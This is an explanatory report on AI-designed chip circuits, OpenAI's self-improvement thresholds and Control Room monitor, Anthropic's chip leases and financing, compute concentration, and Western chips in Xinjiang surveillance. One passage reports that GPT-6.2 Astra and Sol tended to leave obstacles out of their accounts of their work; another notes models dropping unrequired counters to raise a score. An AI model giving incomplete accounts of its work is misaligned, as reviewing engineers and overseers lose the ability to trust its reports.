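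With so many runs, luck is unlikely to explain the difference between models. But a score of 1.0 only means that a design matched the best one anybody at OpenAI had seen under the same rules, so the scale does not compare the models with good human designers. The limit of 16 times the area also let the models use almost as much area as they liked, whereas on Jalapeño they had worked to save it. A company that sells millions of small processors would reject a design that was ten times larger, however fast it was.

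### What the score left out

OpenAI offers a partial explanation for why the models did better from written requirements. When they started from nothing, they could leave out features of the original cores, including some instructions and the performance counters. These counters are registers that count events such as clock cycles and completed instructions. Programmers use them to find out why software runs slowly, and some researchers hope to use them to check what a chip is doing. They do almost nothing for speed on a fixed set of test programs, so leaving them out did not lower the models' scores and may have simplified the design.

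Here the models correctly optimised for the requirements and score that people at OpenAI had written. The case shows that when a model designs a chip, decisions about the chip move into the requirements and the score. On Jalapeño and AMD's chips, the models had to preserve the behaviour of an existing block, so they kept all its functions, including ones nobody had mentioned. A model working from requirements has no existing block to match, so it keeps a function that isn't required and doesn't raise the score only by chance.

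Human designers drop features too, and counters do take up area and use power, but a feature usually has defenders in a design team. An engineer who expects to debug the chip will object when a colleague proposes removing the counters. In an automated search over thousands of designs, that engineer has to object earlier, while somebody is writing the score, and may not know that this is happening. People outside the company have even less chance to object. Security features are especially likely to be dropped, because many of them make a chip slower. Ibex, for example, has an optional feature that inserts dummy instructions to disguise what the processor is doing, which would lower a score based only on speed.

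OpenAI sensibly proposes requiring the missing features, setting a tighter limit on area, and checking the timing after a more realistic physical design. These changes would fix the omissions that OpenAI noticed, but someone would still have to anticipate any others before the chip was manufactured.

### AlphaChip

Google had a similar argument about objectives and evidence several years earlier. In 2021, a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* on a system, later named AlphaChip, that places a chip's large blocks, most of them memory. It learned by trial and error, with a reward that combined estimates of wire length, wire crowding and how densely the parts were packed. The team reported that within six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used it in designing its TPUs.

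Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher, challenged the results inside the company, which fired him in 2022. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found that an older search method and a commercial tool usually did better than Google's system. *Nature* has since retracted a favourable commentary that Kahng had written to accompany the paper. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped the training too soon.

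*Nature* reviewed the paper and left it in place, adding an addendum in 2024. Google released a pre-trained version of the system, but the critics were not satisfied. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, which suggests the system is useful, but Google's engineers could have obtained similar layouts by other means. Outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments because the circuits belong to Google.

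OpenAI's evidence is stronger in one respect, because AMD is a separate company and has put some of the new circuits into a product. But AMD is not a neutral judge, because in 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to six gigawatts of GPUs and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. The best test would be for other engineers to try to match the 14% without AI, using the same circuits and the same amount of time, but AMD would have to allow it.

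### How fast could the loop run?

Suppose that AMD's best result could be repeated every five months. A year contains 2.4 such periods, so the gains would compound to

$$1.14^{12/5} \approx 1.37$$

or about 37% a year. Part of that would have happened anyway. If 14% really is what AMD's engineers would have achieved in a year without AI, the models add the remaining 23 percentage points.

The 37% rate is doubtful because it takes at least two results to measure a rate, and OpenAI has published one. The most obvious improvements also tend to come first. If each five-month pass found half as much as the one before, the gains would be 14%, 7%, 3.5% and so on, and the total would never exceed about 31%. Stronger models might keep finding new improvements, and OpenAI expects more gains on AMD's chips, but nobody has yet shown a second pass on a block that a model had already improved.

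Manufacturing slows the loop further. OpenAI expects Jalapeño's wider rollout only in 2027, so most use of the circuits that o3-mini improved in early 2025 will come about two years later. The next version is due in 2028, with a new one every year after that, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

A company can save up several passes of improvements and put them all into one chip, so the delay does not waste them. But in a loop where a better chip produces a better model, which then designs a better chip, each step has to wait for the one before. Allowing five months for design, six for manufacture and testing, and six more for installation, one turn takes 17 months. A gain of 14% per turn is then just under 10% a year, and the time needed to train the new model would lower that rate further. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, not for training large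 models, so the chip can contribute to the loop only by making it cheaper to run the models that help engineers. If OpenAI improved performance per watt by 14% across all 10 gigawatts that it has planned with Broadcom, it would gain as much computing power as from another 1.4 gigawatts of the same chips, which it could also get by building another data centre or two.

A model that writes a faster kernel for the chip it runs on can benefit from it the same day, whereas a new chip design takes longer to pay off. If a self-reinforcing loop does start, it will therefore probably appear in software long before it appears in circuits. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*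 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The chip results are consistent with both statements, because engineers still choose the targets and approve the changes.

### Faults, and who answers for them

Faster capability growth gets the most attention, but AI-written circuits also bring more ordinary risks for the companies that use them. One is that the engineers who maintain a chip may not understand why a block works. RTL is at least readable, unlike the weights of a neural network. The strongest reply to this worry, and a good one for rewritten blocks, is that people can safely use a block without studying how it works inside if it provably behaves like its predecessor.

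Formal proof gives weaker assurance for designs that start from written requirements, because there is no older circuit to compare them with. Engineers instead have to write down the properties the new circuit must have and prove those. A proof covers only the listed properties, so it would not reveal a missing counter or an extra function that nobody had thought to forbid.

Human sign-off is the other safeguard, and Ho stresses that talented engineers guided the models throughout. But if a smaller team produces more circuits, each engineer has more to review and is more likely to rely on the model's own account of its work, which may be incomplete. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI said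 it was investigating why. Until it knows, engineers would be wiser to trust the verification tool's output than the model's summary.

Responsibility for chip faults is less clear than it used to be. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions because some entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Intel had designed, made and sold the chip, and it set aside $475 million to cover replacements. A faulty circuit in one of AMD's new blocks would have been written by OpenAI's model, checked by Synopsys's software and approved by AMD. Fixing a circuit fault usually means making the chip again. Customers would presumably turn to AMD, which could then try to share the cost, but the companies have not said how they would divide it. People who depend on the customers' services have no contract with any of these companies.

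### Self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for deciding when a model's ability to accelerate AI research becomes dangerous. The framework calls this ability self-improvement and includes it among the capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

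| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet its "High" standard for security controls |
| Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

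OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Before expanding use of the model inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor called Control Room, which can stop a model's tasks.

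OpenAI based the rating on five kinds of test, including finding the cause of failed experiments, training a small language model faster and writing a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip. None of the five covers circuit design. Leaving it out is defensible because software changes take effect sooner, but a large jump in chip-design ability would not show up directly in the rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thinks the tests are adequate if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. He praises the company for admitting the High rating but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

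The Critical threshold has drawn more criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threshold takes effect too late. If development ran at five times the 2024 speed for six months, 30 months of progress would happen before OpenAI had to stop. According to the post, Anthropic used a threshold of twice the speed. AMD's year of progress in under five months is a speed-up of at least 2.4 times. If AI research as a whole had accelerated that much, it would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

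The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of models, so nobody can tell whether one has arrived in a fifth of the time. Outsiders evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, although OpenAI must acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The post proposes a halt once models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as judged by an independent body. The post admits that two months is arbitrary, and building a test from tasks that long would be slow and expensive, but an outside body could at least check whether a model had reached the threshold.

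Some of this may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 30 November, it called on all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). For now, the reviewers named in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Pachocki has suggested that third-party auditors, governments or international bodies could help enforce future standards. Their involvement would answer the complaint that OpenAI certifies itself, but auditors would still need a definition of a model generation to measure how quickly one had arrived.

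## Who gets the chips: long leases, first-call rules and scarce memory

Broadcom, which helped OpenAI turn Jalapeño into a product, expects Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to be its largest customer for AI chips in 2027. Anthropic leases custom accelerators for five years at a time, and it had to describe those leases when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The leases leave fewer accelerators for other buyers, because factories can make only so many. According to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026), Hock Tan told investors in September that demand for 2027 already exceeded Broadcom's planned supply.

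### Checking the $161 billion

Anthropic has signed leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion and accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts of computing capacity that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the filing's figure as about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to develop. Some of the TPUs came into use in 2026, and more will follow from 2027.

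The gigawatts must come from Broadcom, because Anthropic gives none in the filing. Early in 2026, Techzine's *Broadcom* reported that Anthropic would soon install about one gigawatt of these chips. In September, Tan expected Anthropic to add five gigawatts in 2027 and ten in 2028. The total is 16 gigawatts, half of 32, so the share is right. But the period probably runs to late 2028, because most of Anthropic's half is due that year.

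The leases almost certainly do not cover all 16 gigawatts. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study by a research institute that tracks AI's growth, lenders commit $34.5 billion to buy slightly more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. At that price the leases would pay for

$$\frac{161.2}{34.5} \approx 4.7 \text{ gigawatts}$$

or a little more. For the same money to buy 16, the price per gigawatt would have to fall by about two-thirds. A figure near five also fits the regulatory filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, in which Broadcom put Anthropic's new capacity from 2027 at about 3.5 gigawatts. The rest may come through Anthropic's separate contracts with Google, or through leases it has yet to sign.

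### How many chips are in a gigawatt

Companies count computing capacity in gigawatts because electricity often limits what they can build. Turning gigawatts into chips takes a short calculation.

1. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to take up to one million TPUs, and expected them to bring more than a gigawatt into use by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*.
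2. One billion watts divided by one million chips is 1,000 watts per chip. This includes each chip's share of the ordinary processors, network equipment and perhaps cooling around it.
3. If Anthropic took fewer than a million chips, or used more than a gigawatt, the power per chip would be higher. One million chips per gigawatt is therefore a maximum.
4. Jalapeño gives a second estimate. At roughly 160 kilowatts for a rack of 128 chips, a gigawatt would run about 800,000 of them before cooling.

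Anthropic's 16 gigawatts would then power about 13 to 16 million chips. The number for 2028 may be lower, because newer chips tend to use more power. A gigawatt could run at most about 710,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are rated at 1,400 watts each. Chips also differ a great deal in how much work they do.

### How the leases work

Anthropic leases racks of chips from AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, which borrows money to buy them and repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. In the first of these deals, Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which is repaid last. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then cover what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

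A second deal, for $63 billion, followed on 26 October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays the magazine *Fortune*, Broadcom guarantees the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's resale price. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the used racks sold for $20 billion. Since 72.5% of $40 billion is $29 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. The resale price could be low. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them.

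Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can put towards the rent, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Broadcom may therefore lend Anthropic the rent for chips that Broadcom sold, and Anthropic would use it to repay a debt that Broadcom guarantees. Everyone gains while Anthropic grows, but if its business falters, Broadcom loses a customer, a borrower and the value of its guarantee at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that such guarantees can make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the financial system.

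Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This is persuasive for the largest laboratories, but most of the money was available on these terms because Broadcom or Google, which both profit from TPUs, promised to cover some of any losses. A supplier has much less reason to make that promise for a buyer who wants a few hundred chips.

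### Suppliers who are also owners

Broadcom is one of several suppliers that have invested in Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering. Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of those shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The supply figures below come from Tom's Hardware and from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

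| Company | What Anthropic has agreed to pay for | Money the company has in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs | Part of the private sale; loan of up to $42 billion; guarantees |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, until 2033 | Stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, until 2036 | Stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price |
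| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, until 2033 | Part of the private sale |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Part of the private sale |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

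The shares give the suppliers little formal control, and their influence comes from what they charge and how soon they deliver. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board.

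These ties do not prove that anyone has shut out a competitor. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google's chips as well, and Outlook Business notes that Google will offer TPUs through Oracle's cloud from 2027. Both suggest that Google would rather sell chips to its rivals than withhold them. It is harder to predict how a supplier would choose between a customer it partly owns and one it doesn't when there are too few chips for everyone.

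### How easily Anthropic could change course

By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A week earlier the total was $895.4 billion, of which about $214 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as permits and financing. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for Nvidia chips is easier to leave, but Anthropic could also lose those chips quickly, because from March 2027 either side can cancel the whole contract on 90 days' notice.

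In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models. Bills this large seem to make that harder, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But the bills may be a weaker obstacle than they look, because Anthropic still decides how to use the chips its leases commit it to paying for. Serving customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, so if it trained less, it could sell some of the freed capacity, at least while that demand lasted.

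### How the chips are spread across the world

Few companies publish how many accelerators they own, so researchers have to estimate, for example from public reports of large systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and two colleagues, working with Epoch AI, compiles data on 500 such systems. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and governments and universities held much of the rest. The researchers thought their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the percentages are rough. They are probably also skewed if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones.

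Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, of the University of Oxford, looked instead at where cloud companies offer accelerators for rent. In 2025 they found such sites in just over 30 countries, roughly one in six, and American and Chinese companies ran more than nine in ten of the sites. This method works well for identifying which countries have any local access. It is a poor measure of quantity, because a site with a few thousand chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private data centres, where many of the largest systems are.

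Both studies are more than a year old, and the largest contracts have grown a great deal since. Anthropic (2026) said the vast majority of the capacity in its April deal with Google and Broadcom would be in the United States, so the American share has probably not fallen.

### What universities can use

Academic researchers have far fewer chips than AI companies. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, for days or weeks, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. The survey was small and respondents chose to take part, so the exact shares may be off, but the GPU counts would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to match a company with a million chips. With eight GPUs, a group can train a small language model or study a finished one released by someone else,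 but it cannot train a frontier model or check a company's claim about what happens when a model grows ten times larger.

Governments have tried to help researchers get computing time. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public machines and access to services donated by companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It is large for a public research machine, but many projects share it, and it has less than 1% as many chips as a gigawatt-sized site. Germany's JUPITER, one of Europe's most powerful computers, has about 24,000 chips.

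Public machines can be useful without matching Anthropic's, because much research on safety, efficiency and new designs needs hundreds of chips for a few weeks. But it is hard to get those chips at an affordable price when an experiment is ready to run. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing when demand exceeded its contracts, and said it cost much more than long-term capacity. A university that rents chips for one experiment has to buy in that more expensive short-term market with a grant fixed in advance.

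### Why phones and accelerators compete for memory

The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make phone memory, often in the same factories, and both kinds start as silicon wafers. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of thin memory chips linked by thousands of vertical connections drilled through them. The connections take up space, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

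Making the 216 gigabytes of memory in one Jalapeño accelerator takes as much wafer as 648 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 81 phones with 8 gigabytes each. A gigawatt of these accelerators, about 800,000 of them, uses as much wafer as the memory in some 65 million phones, roughly 5 or 6% of the phones sold in a year. The estimate is rough because factories cannot switch all their lines from one product to the other, but it shows why a few data centres can affect phone prices.

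Ordinary memory became more expensive during 2025, and in February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that its contract price would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter alone. IDC, another research firm, predicted that phone shipments would fall by about 13% in 2026, mainly because of the memory shortage. Micron had already decided to stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand.

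Large buyers of accelerators have mostly protected themselves. Broadcom said in early 2026 that it had secured its critical components, including high-bandwidth memory, until at least 2028. Phone makers with thin profit margins have less to offer memory companies, so they either raise prices or put less memory in each phone. Somebody buying a cheap phone in Lagos or Dhaka has no say in this and probably doesn't know that data centres are part of the reason for its price. Memory makers lost a lot of money in the last glut, so their caution about expanding is understandable, and high prices do pay for new factories. But those factories take years to build, and poorer buyers are hurt most in the meantime.

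### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 some American lawmakers tried to give US buyers first call on advanced AI chips through the GAIN AI Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana. A company seeking a licence to sell such chips to China, or to another country under an American arms embargo, would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer better terms. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

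Nvidia argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist while making its exports slower and less certain. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill, which makes sense because both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have been near the front of the queue. The journalist Maggie Eastland recounts that Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the measure. The final defence bill that December did not include it.

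Banks returned to the subject on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. After Huang told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat a bill meant to ensure that. He reminded Huang, who had spoken to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier, that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the details of the bill. Banks has since moved to a tougher measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's recent chips to China for at least 18 months.

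Huang's two positions are less contradictory than Banks suggested, because a person can want American companies to have the best chips and still object to certifying every sale. His reply did not address whether sales to China were delaying American orders. That was plausible in 2025, since chips for both markets compete for TSMC's production lines and the same scarce memory. By late 2026 the Chinese orders were so small that giving American buyers first call on them would free very few chips. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, while Anthropic alone will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips once it has its full capacity.

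The bill also would have done little for most people who cannot get chips. A right to buy first helps only buyers who can pay the market price, so the main winners would have been large cloud companies and laboratories. A start-up with money but no long-standing relationship with Nvidia might have gained too, but a university with a fixed grant would not have, unless Congress had reserved some of the chips or paid for them. The bill applied to chips that companies were about to export, and did not affect contracts between American companies, such as Anthropic's leases.

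### Few owners, and fewer to supervise

The main objection to a handful of companies holding most of the chips is that outsiders have little ability to check them. These companies can decide which research questions get answered, and outsiders cannot repeat their experiments. They also set the price at which everyone else rents chips. When a chipmaker invests in a laboratory that then buys its chips, it is also hard to tell whether an order reflects real demand for AI or the chipmaker's own money coming back.

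The case for concentrating chips among a few operators comes from people who want governments to supervise AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training the most capable models takes thousands of accelerators, which are hard to hide because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them and regulators can count them. Only a few companies design and make the best ones. If a dozen operators ran all the largest systems, inspectors could visit every operator, which would be impossible with ten thousand.

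This argument is strong on visibility, because Anthropic's own filing shows how much a government can learn by requiring a company to disclose its contracts. It is weaker on enforcement, which depends on suppliers being willing to refuse a customer. Broadcom has guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of debt that Anthropic's rent is supposed to repay, so if a regulator asked it to withhold chips from Anthropic, complying could cause Broadcom losses on that debt. A government can still compel a company in that position, but it will face more resistance and better lawyers than if the company stood to lose only a sale. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues themselves warn that controlling computing power can also concentrate political and economic power in the hands of whoever controls it.

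Better data could settle parts of this disagreement. The worry about power over prices would be stronger if small buyers' rental prices kept rising relative to those in long contracts, or if delivery records showed suppliers favouring laboratories they had invested in over others that ordered earlier. It would be weaker if rental prices fell as new factories opened, and if academic groups kept producing results that the large laboratories adopted. The best evidence that concentration helps supervision would be a case in which a regulator learned of a dangerous training run from a cloud company or chipmaker and stopped it. If smaller groups could train equally dangerous models on a few hundred chips, having few large owners would no longer make supervision much easier, but the harms of concentration would remain.

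## Ordinary chips used for mass surveillance: the Urumqi computing centre

Broadcom knows who leases its chips and roughly what they are for, but many chipmakers know less because they sell to companies that build the chips into servers and resell them. Intel and Nvidia sold processors to one such company, the Chinese computer maker Sugon, which used them in a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Xinjiang, in the far west of China, is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and the authorities there have sent around a million people to camps and prisons. In November 2020, Mozur and Clark reported in the New York Times story *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* that the centre processed camera footage for the police.

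### What the centre could do

The centre opened in 2016 and used Intel and Nvidia chips from the start. In August 2017, local officials said it would support a police surveillance project called Sharp Eyes and could search 100 million photos in a second. By 2018, according to company disclosures, it could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once. At that rate, it could analyse 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take one person more than eight years to watch at eight hours a day.

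Sugon wrote that its software combined the footage with facial recognition and with data from checkpoints and Wi-Fi hot spots. It said the computers had helped the police move from tracking people after an event to predicting what they would do. In Xinjiang, this often meant arresting people for signs of supposed disloyalty, such as displaying Muslim piety, having relatives abroad, or owning two phones or none. Security forces ran two data centres next door, and six prisons and re-education centres were nearby.

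Most of these figures come from officials and Sugon, who had reasons to exaggerate. Sugon told the *Times* that it had intended the centre for tracking licence plates and similar city tasks, that the systems had worked badly, and that it had since switched them to other uses. But in September 2020 official media still described the centre as processing video and images. When a *Times* reporter tried to visit in 2019, plainclothes police followed him and a guard turned him away.

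The hardware is better documented. The centre's computer ranked 221st among the world's fastest supercomputers in 2018. New chips, Intel's Xeon Gold 5118 general-purpose processor and Nvidia's Tesla V100 accelerator, raised it to 135th in November 2019. The ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations, so it confirms the computer's computing power but not how the police used it.

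### What Intel and Nvidia said they knew

Both companies said they had not known about what they called misuse of their technology. They had sold the chips to Sugon, which supplies Chinese military and security forces but also makes computers for ordinary businesses. Mozur and Clark found no evidence that the sales broke any law, since they took place before the United States restricted exports to Sugon in 2019.

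Nvidia, or at least its marketing staff, knew that the centre watched people, and the company denied only that it knew anything was wrong with that. About five years earlier, its marketing materials in China had promoted the Urumqi complex and boasted that a "high capacity video surveillance application" there had satisfied the customer. Nvidia replied that the materials referred to older products, that video surveillance was then a normal part of discussions about "smart cities", and that it had no reason to expect an improper use.

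Intel said it had stopped selling chips to Sugon for supercomputers but still sold the company less powerful ones, and that it would restrict or end business with any customer it found to be violating human rights. In December 2020, Rubio and McGovern (2020), a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman, wrote to Intel's chief executive about the centre. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Nvidia's chief executive received a similar letter. The main American response was a series of export bans.

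Demand for Nvidia's chips in the region continued. The Decoder summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, whose developers expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. The developers did not explain in the project documents how they would get the chips. The plans suggest that local developers were still planning around American chips despite the bans. They are not evidence of more police surveillance, since at least one of the projects was meant for a company that rents out computing power.

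### The Associated Press investigation

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, gives a much broader account of American technology in Chinese policing. It concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the system. The reporters used tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, along with government blueprints and interviews with more than 100 people. They also had over 4,000 procurement bids, according to the Associated Press, many of which showed Chinese police buying foreign technology.

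The roles of four of the companies ranged from supplying parts to designing police systems. The details below come from Kang's article and the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*.

| Company | What the reporters found | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras, until sanctions; in 2022, promoted two other surveillance firms' use of its chips | The later relationships have ended; it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police |
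| Intel | Also worked with the three camera companies; helped a Chinese firm that sold to Xinjiang police improve its fingerprint readers | No technical work with the fingerprint firm since 2024; it would "act swiftly" on credible misuse |
| Dell | Promoted a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition" in 2019 | It conducts rigorous checks to comply with export controls |
| IBM | Worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design national policing systems | These were "old, stale interactions", and any misuse is outside its control |

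Software also helped to decide whom the police detained, according to the investigation. Landasoft had once sold IBM's i2 analysis software to the police. It copied that software to build part of a platform that combined police data into files on much of Xinjiang's population. The platform gave people labels such as "studied abroad", and officials used the files to calculate risk scores. In one week of 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. In February 2018 it flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist, because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Police made her sign a confession and took her to a camp. The Xinjiang government denies large-scale human rights violations and says it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime.

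Very little of that process needs an AI chip. Looking up travel records and adding up a score is ordinary database work, which any modern server can do for millions of people. Accelerators mattered more for the cameras, which a former police officer said often misidentified people. The investigation therefore makes a strong case against the companies that helped design the databases and analysis software. It also shows convincingly who used the chips, but not how many of the detentions depended on them.

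### Could the chip have told a hospital from a police force?

The claim about 100 million photos shows what surveillance asks of a chip. Face-search software turns each photo into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, such that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To find someone, the computer multiplies that person's list by each stored list, number by number, and adds up the products. The highest totals are the likeliest matches. Each comparison takes 512 multiplications and about as many additions, so a search of 100 million photos takes

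$$10^8 \times 512 \times 2 \approx 10^{11} \text{ operations}$$

A V100 can perform about 14 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic would take less than a hundredth of a second. At four bytes per number, the lists take up about 205 billion bytes, which would fit in the memory of seven of the larger-memory V100s. The officials' claim is therefore easy to believe, and a small police department could do the same with a few cards. Analysing 1,000 video feeds at once takes far more computation, because the computer has to find the faces and turn them into lists before it can search for them.

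A hospital that wants to find past scans resembling a new patient's can do the same multiplication. In both cases the chip receives lists of numbers, which don't indicate whether they came from a face or a lung. The V100 also has circuits that decode compressed video, and a maker could limit how many streams they handle at once. That would hinder a police camera network much more than a hospital, but it would also hinder television companies and traffic planners, and the police could still decode video with software on an ordinary processor. Lawmakers have since proposed that chips report their location, which could have shown that a chip was in Urumqi but not which building's cameras it served.

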